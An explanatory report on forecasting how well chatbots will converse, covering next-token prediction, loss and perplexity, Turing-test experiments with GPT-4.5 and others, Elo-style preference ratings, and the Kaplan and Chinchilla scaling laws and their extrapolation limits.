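# Projecting how well chatbots will converse from how fast language models are improving

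## What is being projected, and the steps of the argument

An artificial speaker is a machine that can converse with people in ordinary language, by text or voice, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. These machines have quickly become better at conversation, and many people infer that they will soon reach some higher level, such as conversing on any subject, or so naturally that nobody can tell them from a person. Such an inference is a projection. It combines a record of the past with assumptions about the future, and is no more reliable than those assumptions.

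Philosophers were using the term "artificial speakers" before any of these products existed. *Minds and Machines* published a special issue on the subject in 2021, with topics ranging from the signals that robots give off unintentionally to what deep learning might contribute to theoretical linguistics (Springer Professional, *Special Issue*, 2021). In *Introduction to the Special Issue on “Artificial Speakers”*, Kempt, Bellon and Nähr-Wagener (2021) had in mind machines able to hold a "phenomenologically rich" conversation, roughly one that feels to the human like talking with someone. (This report uses the term in a weaker sense that implies nothing about understanding.) The introduction also argues that arguments about whether a machine can take part in moral discussion have no basis without knowledge of what current systems do, and that some engineering aims draw on philosophers' accounts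 of language. A philosopher who works this way and wants to write about machines that do not exist yet must also forecast what those machines will do.

Minds and Machines' *Call for Papers*, with a deadline of October 2020, had already forecast that open-domain chatbots, meaning chatbots for any subject rather than a single task, "will soon be capable of holding conversations on a virtually unlimited range of topics". It gives no date, measure of success or reason to expect the change. Breadth is also a low standard, since a chatbot can reply on every topic and still reply badly. Even so, the forecast seems to have come true. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes chatbots as close enough to human level in conversation that the urge to talk about them in human terms is "almost overwhelming". But a forecast can come true for reasons its makers didn't have, so judging the next one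 requires some knowledge of how chatbots work.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. A neural network is a large web of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The pieces of text are called tokens and are usually words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, but words in other languages are split more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model gives each possible next token a probability. In the book's running example, "So long and thanks for", the next word "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

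A model that can predict text can also write it. Suppose a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The software first assembles the prompt, which is the text the model will continue. It contains the question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and usually a system prompt, a hidden opening instruction from the developer about the assistant's role and tone. The software splits the prompt into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute probabilities for the next token, and "Charles" presumably gets a high one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. The model's weights do not change during the conversation, so anything it picks up from the exchange is held only in the prompt and is lost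 when the conversation ends.

The weights come from training, and the first and broadest stage is pre-training. Developers run the model over billions or trillions of tokens, many of them from the web. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The model learns grammar and a good deal of factual knowledge as by-products, because they help with prediction.

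The ability to predict text does not directly make a model good at conversation. When researchers told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, which could have come from a worksheet of such exercises, but it is useless as a reply.

Developers deal with this in post-training, the later training that shapes a pre-trained model's behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people or another model judged better. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards correct responses on tasks where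 a program can check them, such as arithmetic. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, published two years earlier, described the whole training process in only two steps, next-token training and then fine-tuning for dialogue and on feedback from human raters. Verifiable rewards are less suited to conversation, because a program can check that a reply has the right length or contains a given word but has no correct answer to compare it with when the question is whether it was tactful.

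Researchers follow progress in prediction with a number called loss. Take a text that the model has not seen. For each token, find the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm and drop the minus sign; the loss is the average over all the tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and lower is better for both. Here is the calculation for the two tokens "all the" after "So long and thanks for", first with an invented weak model and then with the textbook's probabilities:

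- Weak model, probabilities 0.25 and 0.25: loss (1.39 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.39, perplexity 4.0.
- Textbook model, probabilities 0.44 and 0.77: loss (0.82 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.54, perplexity 1.7.

A perplexity of 4 means that the weak model is as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among four words at every step.

Neither number measures conversation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes a similar point about scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and its compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). In their original form, these formulas describe how well a model predicts unseen text of the kind it trained on. Researchers still have to show how that ability relates to any skill people care about.

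### Four premises and a conclusion

The inference from past gains to future conversation comes apart like this:

1. Some measure of conversational skill has risen over time along a curve.
2. Identified causes produced the rise, such as more compute, more data or better post-training.
3. Those causes will continue, at a known rate, until date Y.
4. The curve keeps its shape: the same push goes on buying the same gain, and no ceiling (a level that the measure cannot pass, or that the method cannot get beyond) comes in below level X.
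5. So skill will reach level X by date Y.

Software engineering offers a real projection with most of these parts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that AI systems could, about 80% of the time, finish programming tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and that this task length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If the trend continued, systems would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. This projection has a measure, a rate and two dates, and its "if" covers premises 3 and 4. The report also points out a weakness in premise 1. The test tasks leave out much of the mess of real work, such as incomplete information, so the measure may overstate progress.

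The trend line alone doesn't establish premise 2, because it would look the same whatever had caused it. Bengio and colleagues separately identify the causes as compute, data and more efficient algorithms, all of which have grown exponentially. They report that earlier gains came largely from using bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training, but that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. An analyst who looks only at the curve will miss this change, because the curve can keep rising while its causes shift.

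There is less evidence on which to base projections for conversation. By their account, projections outside software are scarce, and it is unclear how far gains will carry over to fields where training data are limited and performance is hard to assess. Conversational data are plentiful, but the quality of a conversation is hard to assess.

In an invented example, a company tests its chatbot every year on hour-long conversations and records the share in which the bot never contradicts itself. The share was 40% in 2023, 50% in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 70% in 2026, and each year the company used four times as much training compute as the year before. An analyst concludes that each fourfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points and that the company will keep quadrupling its compute, so the share will reach 90% in 2028. We can see how much this projection depends on each premise by supposing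 that one premise at a time is false.

| Premise that fails | What turns out to be true | Score in 2027 | Score in 2028 | Year the score reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The analyst was right | 80% | 90% | 2028 |
| 1, the measure | The test conversations had leaked into the training data | 80% | 90% | 2028, but on the leaked test only |
| 2, the causes | Compute bought three points a year; the other seven came from a stock of practice dialogues that ran out in 2026 | 73% | 76% | 2033 |
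| 3, continuation | Compute only doubles each year | 75% | 80% | 2030 |
| 4, the shape | Each year's gain is half the last one | 75% | 77.5% | Never |

The leaked test is the worst case, because the score can reach the projected level on time even if the skill does not. It is also plausible. Kearns collects studies in which models had been trained on test questions, and others in which scores changed sharply when researchers reworded a question or changed the names in an arithmetic problem.

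At the bottom of the table, a slowdown in compute delays the result by two years and a flattening curve rules it out for good, yet both give 75% in 2027. The mistake about causes gives 73%, a difference that test noise could easily hide. An analyst who saw an early shortfall would therefore know that something had gone wrong but would have to guess what it was.

### The present method, or any method

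Premises can also fail in ways that make progress faster than projected. Suppose that in 2027 the company finds a better post-training recipe and the share jumps to 90% a year early. Whether the analyst was right depends on what she was forecasting.

A same-method projection is a forecast of what the present training method will yield with more compute and data. An any-method projection is a forecast of what the best systems will do at a given date, using whatever methods exist then. The result from the new method confirms the any-method claim that some chatbot would score 90% by 2028, but it is not evidence for the same-method claim that quadrupling compute adds ten points. Nobody will now test that second claim unless the company also trains a model with the old method.

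Both kinds of projection can go wrong, as past technologies show. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI up to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical analogue. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery had a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s, then slowed once the existing methods had used up the easy finds, so anyone who extended the 1960 record, trusting that new methods would turn up, would have guessed too high. DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because new methods came along, and a projection based on the methods of 2000 would have been far too low.

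An any-method projection therefore still needs a premise about causes, though a different one. It assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods about as often as before, and that the new methods will help about as much. This is harder to check than a compute budget. Bengio and colleagues regard all four scenarios as plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. In the scenario where progress slows, social interaction is one of the weaknesses that existing training methods solve only imperfectly. In the scenario where rapid progress continues, developers overcome such limits by extending existing approaches or inventing new ones, and the forecast does not depend on which.

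It is also hard to say what counts as the same method. Jurafsky and Martin stress that answering a question, following an instruction and training are all just token prediction. By that description, the chatbots of 2024 and 2026 share a method. But if the method is the two-step recipe of 2024, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had already changed it by 2026. A forecaster could defend almost any failed same-method projection by loosening the description afterwards, so she has to fix the description before the results come in.

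### Performance and meaning

Everything so far concerns performance, meaning what the machine produces and how people respond to it. Whether the machine means what it says is a separate question. In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) imagine a speed-camera system that writes letters to drivers. Its letter "verbally signals" that the driver owes 50 euros, because people designed the system to convey the information in its sentences. Green and Michel doubt that the system also asserts this, because an assertion is a speech act, like a promise or a warning, and the system lacks the objectives such an act would require. A later version might write clearer letters, or letters that more drivers believed, without coming any closer to asserting anything.

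Better performance has not ended the argument. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Milliere and Buckner, 2024) describes how the proficiency of models like GPT-4 prompted disagreement about whether they have any linguistic competence. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that talking with such a system is genuine conversation rather than a simulation of it, even if the machine has no subjective understanding. People on every side could accept the same test scores, so a projection can leave the dispute open if it makes claims only about what was measured. The invented company's curve might support the claim that by 2028 the bot will get through nine conversations in ten without contradicting itself, but not the claim that it will know what it is talking about.

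## Measuring how well a machine converses

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the oldest measure of machine conversation and forecast how well computers would do on it. In the version of his game that people now call the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine posing as a person, and tries to pick out the person. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. A machine therefore meets this standard if interrogators mistake it for the person in at least 30% of games, compared with the 50% expected if they guessed at random.

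Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but he did estimate the size of the job. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of the brain's storage, so he would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits (about 125 megabytes, or half of what he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*). Speed was no obstacle, since parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method and suggested writing a simple program, like a child's mind, and then teaching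 it.

This was an any-method projection, and some of its premises held up better than others. Ordinary home computers had more than 125 megabytes of storage well before 2000, but nobody had worked out what to put in it. The method that eventually worked is more like teaching the child than employing the sixty programmers. It also uses far more storage than Turing allowed. The weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, are 405 billion numbers, which take up about 6,500 times his figure at 16 bits each.

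Chatbots were far from meeting the forecast when it came due. Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner contest, an annual Turing-test competition for chatbots, in early 2000. Judges told humans from machines correctly 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). One effective question was what the letter M looks like upside down. *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001) treats the result as disconfirming the forecast and mentions that no serious competitor from AI research was on the horizon.

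Programs fooled a larger share of judges in other contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that PC Therapist fooled 50% of its judges in 1991 and Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014. It explains that the trials were very small and their results "not reliably projectible", so they are weak evidence that Turing's forecast came true nine years early or that chatbots then got worse for two decades.

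To extend a trend in test scores, an analyst needs the test to stay the same from year to year and the judges to be comparable. Otherwise, the trend will reflect changes in the test or the judges. A gain of a given size also has to represent the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top, and there has to be room above the latest score for further progress to register. Tests of conversation, including the most careful experiment so far, have trouble with all of these requirements.

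### The three-party test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 people play 1,023 games. The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows and had up to five minutes before choosing which was the person. Games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

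The four machines were OpenAI's language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's language model LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. ELIZA uses hand-written rules to pick out keywords and turn the user's statements back into questions. Jones and Bergen included it to check that interrogators could identify a weak machine. Every language model got a basic prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also got a persona prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The percentages below are the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the human.

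| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With a persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people it played against almost three times in four. In the bottom two rows, GPT-4o, from 2024, scores two points lower than ELIZA, from 1966, a difference well within chance. Hardly anyone who has used both programs would accept that machine conversation made no progress in those 58 years. It would be just as wrong to credit the model with the whole 52-point gain, in about a year, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 with its persona. The move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 on the basic prompt accounts for 15 of those points, and the persona adds the other 37.

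Even that division is rough, because how much a persona helps depends on the model. The same instructions added 37 points for GPT-4.5 but only 18 for LLaMa, though the two had scored about the same with the basic prompt. GPT-4o would probably have done better with a persona too. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77% of the time in that test.

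Jones and Bergen don't think that the need for a persona undermines the result, because every program needs instructions and a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI. They also argue that stylistic tricks aren't enough to pass a three-party game, since the model has to seem more human than the person in the other window. This is a good defence of the claim that these models can pass, but it is less help in drawing a trend line, which requires deciding what to hold fixed. Giving every model the same prompt keeps the test constant but favours whichever model the prompt suits. Using the best prompt anyone can find for each model better measures what it can do, but then the line also rises as people get better at writing prompts.

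Whether a machine has passed also depends on the scoring. Turing's 70% was a forecast about the year 2000, while his question was whether interrogators would go wrong as often as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a continuing debate over whether to use the 70% figure, require the machine to do better than chance, or return to the comparison with the man. GPT-4.5 on the basic prompt meets Turing's forecast, about 25 years late, because interrogators were right in 64% of its games. It does not do better than chance, because it won fewer than half of them. How it would do on the comparison with the man is unknown, because Jones and Bergen ran no games with men posing as women.

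### The judges are part of the measurement

The Prolific workers identified the human 73% of the time against ELIZA, which came within three points of meeting Turing's forecast. The judges at Dartmouth had managed 91% against programs more than thirty years newer than ELIZA. Some of the people ELIZA fooled said they judged it human because it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI, so it benefited from the politeness of modern chatbots. Jones and Bergen conclude that a score reflects how well a witness fits the interrogator's ideas of people and of AI, and that these ideas may change quickly. An unchanged program from 1966 could therefore score differently from one decade to the next.

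The choice of judges affected the results as much as the choice of model. LLaMa with its persona fooled 45% of the undergraduates and 65% of the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. Age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict who would judge well, so an analyst can't easily correct for a change of judges.

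Having different judges read the same conversations shows the judge's effect more clearly. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of transcripts from the same experiment and had language models and detection software pick out the human. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable each word is, in 89.4%. GPT-3.5 was right in 39.9%, which is worse than guessing. The same mach”s transcripts can therefore be hard or easy to tell from a human's, depending on the judge.

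The persona also fooled the machine judges. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 95.8% to 59.0% when the witness had a persona, and the human interrogators' score fell from 68.5% to 39.9%. GPTZero's score held steady, though it scored only 59.0% on ELIZA, whose sentences come from rules rather than from a language model. Hager and colleagues caution that the best judges are newer than the models they judged and may have seen those models' output in training, so they might score lower against models as new as themselves.

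An interrogator can fail to identify a machine because the text contains no clues or because she misses them. The machine has matched people only in the first case. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases using over 3,800 human judges. They collected written answers to short stories about topics such as irony and deception, and paired a person's answer with a model's. Judges had to spot the AI in one version of the task and the human in the other. The researchers measured the judges' sensitivity on a scale where zero means guessing.

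| | Answers by GPT-4 | Answers by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, spotting the AI | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Human judges, spotting the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same model as judge, spotting the AI | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same model as judge, spotting the human | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| Simple statistical classifier, share correct | 98.3% | 92.5% |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, people's accuracy at identifying the source of a text fell much closer to chance, but the text changed much less. A simple classifier using features such as length, typos and punctuation could still tell the sources apart 92.5% of the time, and GPT-5 picked up on the same features when it acted as a judge. These were single written answers, and a live interrogator can ask follow-up questions, so the figures don't directly apply to conversation. Still, someone who plotted only the human judges' results would conclude that the gap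 had nearly closed, even though most of the distinguishing evidence remained in the text.

### Later tests, and why the scale runs out

Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games with 205 new Prolific workers, extending each game from five minutes to fifteen, which gave the machines more time to slip up. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time made little apparent difference for the language models. The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because the model, the time limit and the people had all changed. Testing both models under the same conditions might have settled the question, but a company can end a trend line by withdrawing an old model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4.5.

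Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than models had done in English, because it had presumably seen less Finnish in training and because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written language. They preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with no time limit, which lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The prediction failed, with judges right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

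Half of the judges looked first at the language, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and these judgements were wrong more often than right. They did better when they went by memories and feelings or by the known habits of language models. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and had it write its own persona. GPT-4.5 had needed a persona written by researchers to pass, so newer models may be better at working out how to seem human. The difference may instead come from the format, in which the software kept the model's answers about as long as the person's.

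Passing this test is weak evidence, because the criterion was only that the judges' accuracy not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to satisfy with fewer games. Leaving out the three undecided games, the judges were right 52% of the time, but with 33 games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. At 68%, the judges would be quite good. A forecaster should therefore plot the estimate with its margin of error and ignore the pass verdict.

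The test also has a ceiling, which a bigger sample would not remove. When interrogators can do no better than guess, the machine is as human-like as these judges can detect, and the score is 50%. If next year's model is wiser, funnier and better at explaining things, the interrogators will still be guessing and the score will stay at 50%. An analyst who saw the scores level off there could easily report that progress had stopped, when the test had only reached the limit of what it can measure.

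A rise from 50% to GPT-4.5's 73% may reflect a better fit to what interrogators expect of a person, with no gain in conversation. At 100%, interrogators would be telling person and machine apart perfectly but attaching the wrong labels. GPT-4 partly did this when Zhao and colleagues used it to identify the human. Its sensitivity was negative because it distinguished the answers by length but mislabelled them. Jones and Bergen point out that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat window, and that a real witness might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

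Some gains in knowledge or skill would even lower the score unless the machine hid them. In Turing's sample dialogue, the machine pauses for about 30 seconds over a sum and then gets it wrong. In Jones and Bergen's games, one of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something.

One response is to make the game harder. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chatbot to impersonate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages, and had 20 friends and colleagues try to tell the two apart. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. When the chatbot instead competed with the person's friends to give the better impersonation, they picked the chatbot in 7 of 10. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive. *Book your room in the Turing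 Hotel!* (2026) describes a group discussion among 17 people and 19 language models in which every participant judges the others, and some models still pass as human. Harder games give chatbots' scores some room to rise, but each game starts a new series with no history, and scores in any game of picking the genuine player still reach a limit once judges can only guess.

### Ratings without a ceiling

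Developers more often compare chatbots with each other. A person sees replies from two chatbots to the same prompt and says which is better, and a formula turns many such votes into ratings. The best-known formula is Elo, which comes from chess. If chatbot A has rating R_A and chatbot B has rating R_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

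Suppose A has 1300 and B has 1200. The exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, 10 to that power is 0.56, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. Each vote then changes both ratings. With a step size of 32, a common choice, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.64) = 11.5 points if it wins, and B loses the same number. If B wins, it gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points, because that result was less expected.

These ratings have no upper limit. If each year's chatbot is preferred to the previous year's 64% of the time, the top rating climbs by 100 points a year. But if the measure is how often voters prefer each new chatbot to the first one, the results go 64%, 76%, 85%, 91%, 95%, and progress appears to be levelling off. Whether an analyst sees a straight line or a plateau therefore depends on the scale, and the same is true of other measures. Kearns notes that different metrics have led researchers to conflicting accounts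 of whether language models' abilities appear suddenly.

Elo points at least have a fixed meaning, since every 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by 1.8. We can put the Turing-test results on this scale by treating each game as a contest between the machine and a person. GPT-4.5 scores 100 points below the average human witness with the basic prompt and 173 above with the persona, so the persona is worth about 270 points. The conversion makes the steps on the scale equal, but they still measure changes in the odds of winning rather than in conversational skill.

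These ratings have no ceiling, but they are only relative. Adding 500 to every chatbot's rating would not change the formula's predictions. A chatbot rated 1300 could be a superb conversationalist or just the best of a poor group, and no rating corresponds to talking as well as a person unless people are among the competitors. Ratings from different years are comparable only if some of the old chatbots stay in the contest and voters' tastes don't change. The second condition is doubtful, because people used to good chatbots may well vote differently from people trying their first. Developers also train models on this kind of judgement in preference alignment, so a rating can rise because a model has learned what voters like, whether or not it converses better.

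There is evidence that companies have skewed the ratings as well. Kearns cites a study of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from visitors' votes, in which Singh and colleagues (2025) showed that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted the comparisons. If a company privately enters ten equally good versions of a chatbot, and each gets 1,000 votes against an opponent of the same strength, their ratings will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the company then publishes only the best, its rating will be about 17 points too high on average, an advantage that a rival entering a single version doesn't get. Those 17 points are worth only two or three extra wins in every hundred votes, but they can change the order at the top of a close table.

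Researchers can also score a chatbot without a head-to-head comparison, for instance by the share of its replies that raters find sensible and specific, or by how much a conversation changes someone's opinion. The share of good replies can't go above 100%. Opinion change has no such obvious limit, but a chatbot can be persuasive and still be unpleasant to talk to.

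## What more computing power and data buy, and whether they can keep growing

Scores that depend on judges can change when the judges change. Loss is steadier because a model tested on the same text, split into the same tokens, gets the same result no matter who runs the test. Scaling laws also relate loss to what a developer puts into training, and anyone who expects bigger models to converse better is relying on one of these laws or a vaguer version of one.

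The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the runs.

- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. After "I had lunch with my", the next word could be "sister", "boss" or "lawyer", and no model can always know which one the writer chose.
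- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The last two terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given factor divides its term by the same amount however large N or D already is. Doubling a model's size therefore shrinks the size term by the same percentage whether the model is small or huge, but the huge model improves much less because its size term is already much smaller.

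Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights then takes about four more, for a total of six.

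### A worked example

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, quote a set of constants for text from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*: E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1488, and 0.35 for both exponents. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, they give:

- Size term: 521 / (10⁹)^0.35 = 521 / 1,413 = 0.37
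- Data term: 1488 / (2 × 10¹⁰)^0.35 = 1488 / 4,030 = 0.37
- Loss: 1.87 + 0.37 + 0.37 = 2.61
- Compute: 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

With a hundred times the compute, the developer can make both the model and the dataset ten times larger, because C depends on the product of N and D. Each term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.35, or 2.24, and the loss falls to about 2.20. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, falls from 13.6 to 9.0. An ideal predictor would have a perplexity of 6.5.

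If she instead used all the new compute to train a bigger model on the same 20 billion tokens, the loss would fall only to 2.31. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 2.24, because the data term would still be 0.37. The supply of new text therefore matters as much as the supply of chips.

The returns also diminish quickly. Each halving of the part of the loss above E multiplies the compute required by about 52.

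### How Hoffmann revised Kaplan's law

Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier set of laws in 2020. In their law for compute (C), loss is proportional to 1/C^0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. The law sets no minimum loss. They knew the loss had to level off before it reached zero, but saw no sign of this in their data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained very large models on fairly little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher, a later model, had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

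Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attributed part of the disagreement to the training schedule Kaplan's team used. A training program follows a schedule that makes large adjustments to the model's weights early on and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and sometimes recorded the loss partway through, before the smaller adjustments had lowered it. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedule, which distorted the comparison between size and data. Hoffmann's team also used larger models, mostly above 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

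They then tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. With the constants from the worked example, the formula predicts a loss of 2.04 for Chinchilla and 2.06 for Gopher. The difference is small, but a well-balanced model would need only about half of Gopher's compute to reach 2.06.

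For a forecaster, the revision matters most for data. If compute grows 625-fold, developers need about 6 times as much text on Kaplan's plan and 25 times as much on Hoffmann's. A forecaster relying on Kaplan's 2020 law would have greatly underestimated the risk of the world running out of text.

Hoffmann's constants are also open to question. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the original data to check them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published constants were inconsistent with the results of the other two methods Hoffmann's team used.

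### Predicting large models from small ones

The best-known success of a scaling law is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained smaller models by the same method, with up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where c is the floor. The company made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from it, and the prediction was very accurate.

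This is good evidence that projections of loss can work over a long range when the training method stays the same. But it comes from one training run, OpenAI chose to publish the result, and outsiders can't check it because GPT-4's size and compute are secret. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code rather than ordinary prose, let alone conversation. OpenAI chose loss partly because it is less noisy than other measures.

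*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a detailed test of a scaling law on models of particle-physics data. The researchers fitted the law to runs with at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, then trained five larger models using up to 113 times as much compute. All five came within 1% of the predicted loss.

Several papers from 2026 examine when such predictions go wrong. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows how a small uncertainty in the exponent makes the forecast more uncertain the further it extends beyond the fitted runs. A change in the training data or method can also alter the curve, and fitting the old runs more carefully won't reveal that change.

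The floor is also hard to estimate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and could predict the loss of models about ten times larger. When they extended the curves further, fits to different samples of runs gave widely different estimates of the floor. The floor matters more in longer-range forecasts because the other terms shrink towards zero, but small runs contain little information about it. In one comparison of two network designs, which design was predicted to do better at very large scale depended on whether the researchers fitted a separate floor for each or a single floor for both.

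The researchers also found that trying too few training settings can hide a scaling law, because small models are very sensitive to settings such as how fast the weights change. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no law. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

Another problem arises when every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, which is common because a ratio of about 20 is best for a given compute budget. Kricheli and colleagues show that forecasters cannot use such runs to separate the effect of model size from that of data. In the worked example, D is always 20 times N. Replacing A = 521 and B = 1488 with A = 900 and B = 407 still gives 2.61 for the small model and 2.20 for the large one. But for a model with 100 billion parameters and only 20 billion tokens, the original constants give 2.31 and the new ones give 2.10. A forecaster with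 data from only one ratio could not tell which pair was right. That would be a serious problem if text ran short, because developers would then have to abandon the usual ratio.

In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, Kricheli's team compared runs from a narrow range of ratios of data to model size with runs that varied size and data independently. The varied runs gave better predictions in 97% of 1,500 comparisons. In runs released by other groups, some with far larger models, the varied runs gave better predictions in only about half of the comparisons by the team's main criterion, although the competing sets also contained several ratios. The mathematical problem is therefore real, but how much it matters for large models is uncertain.

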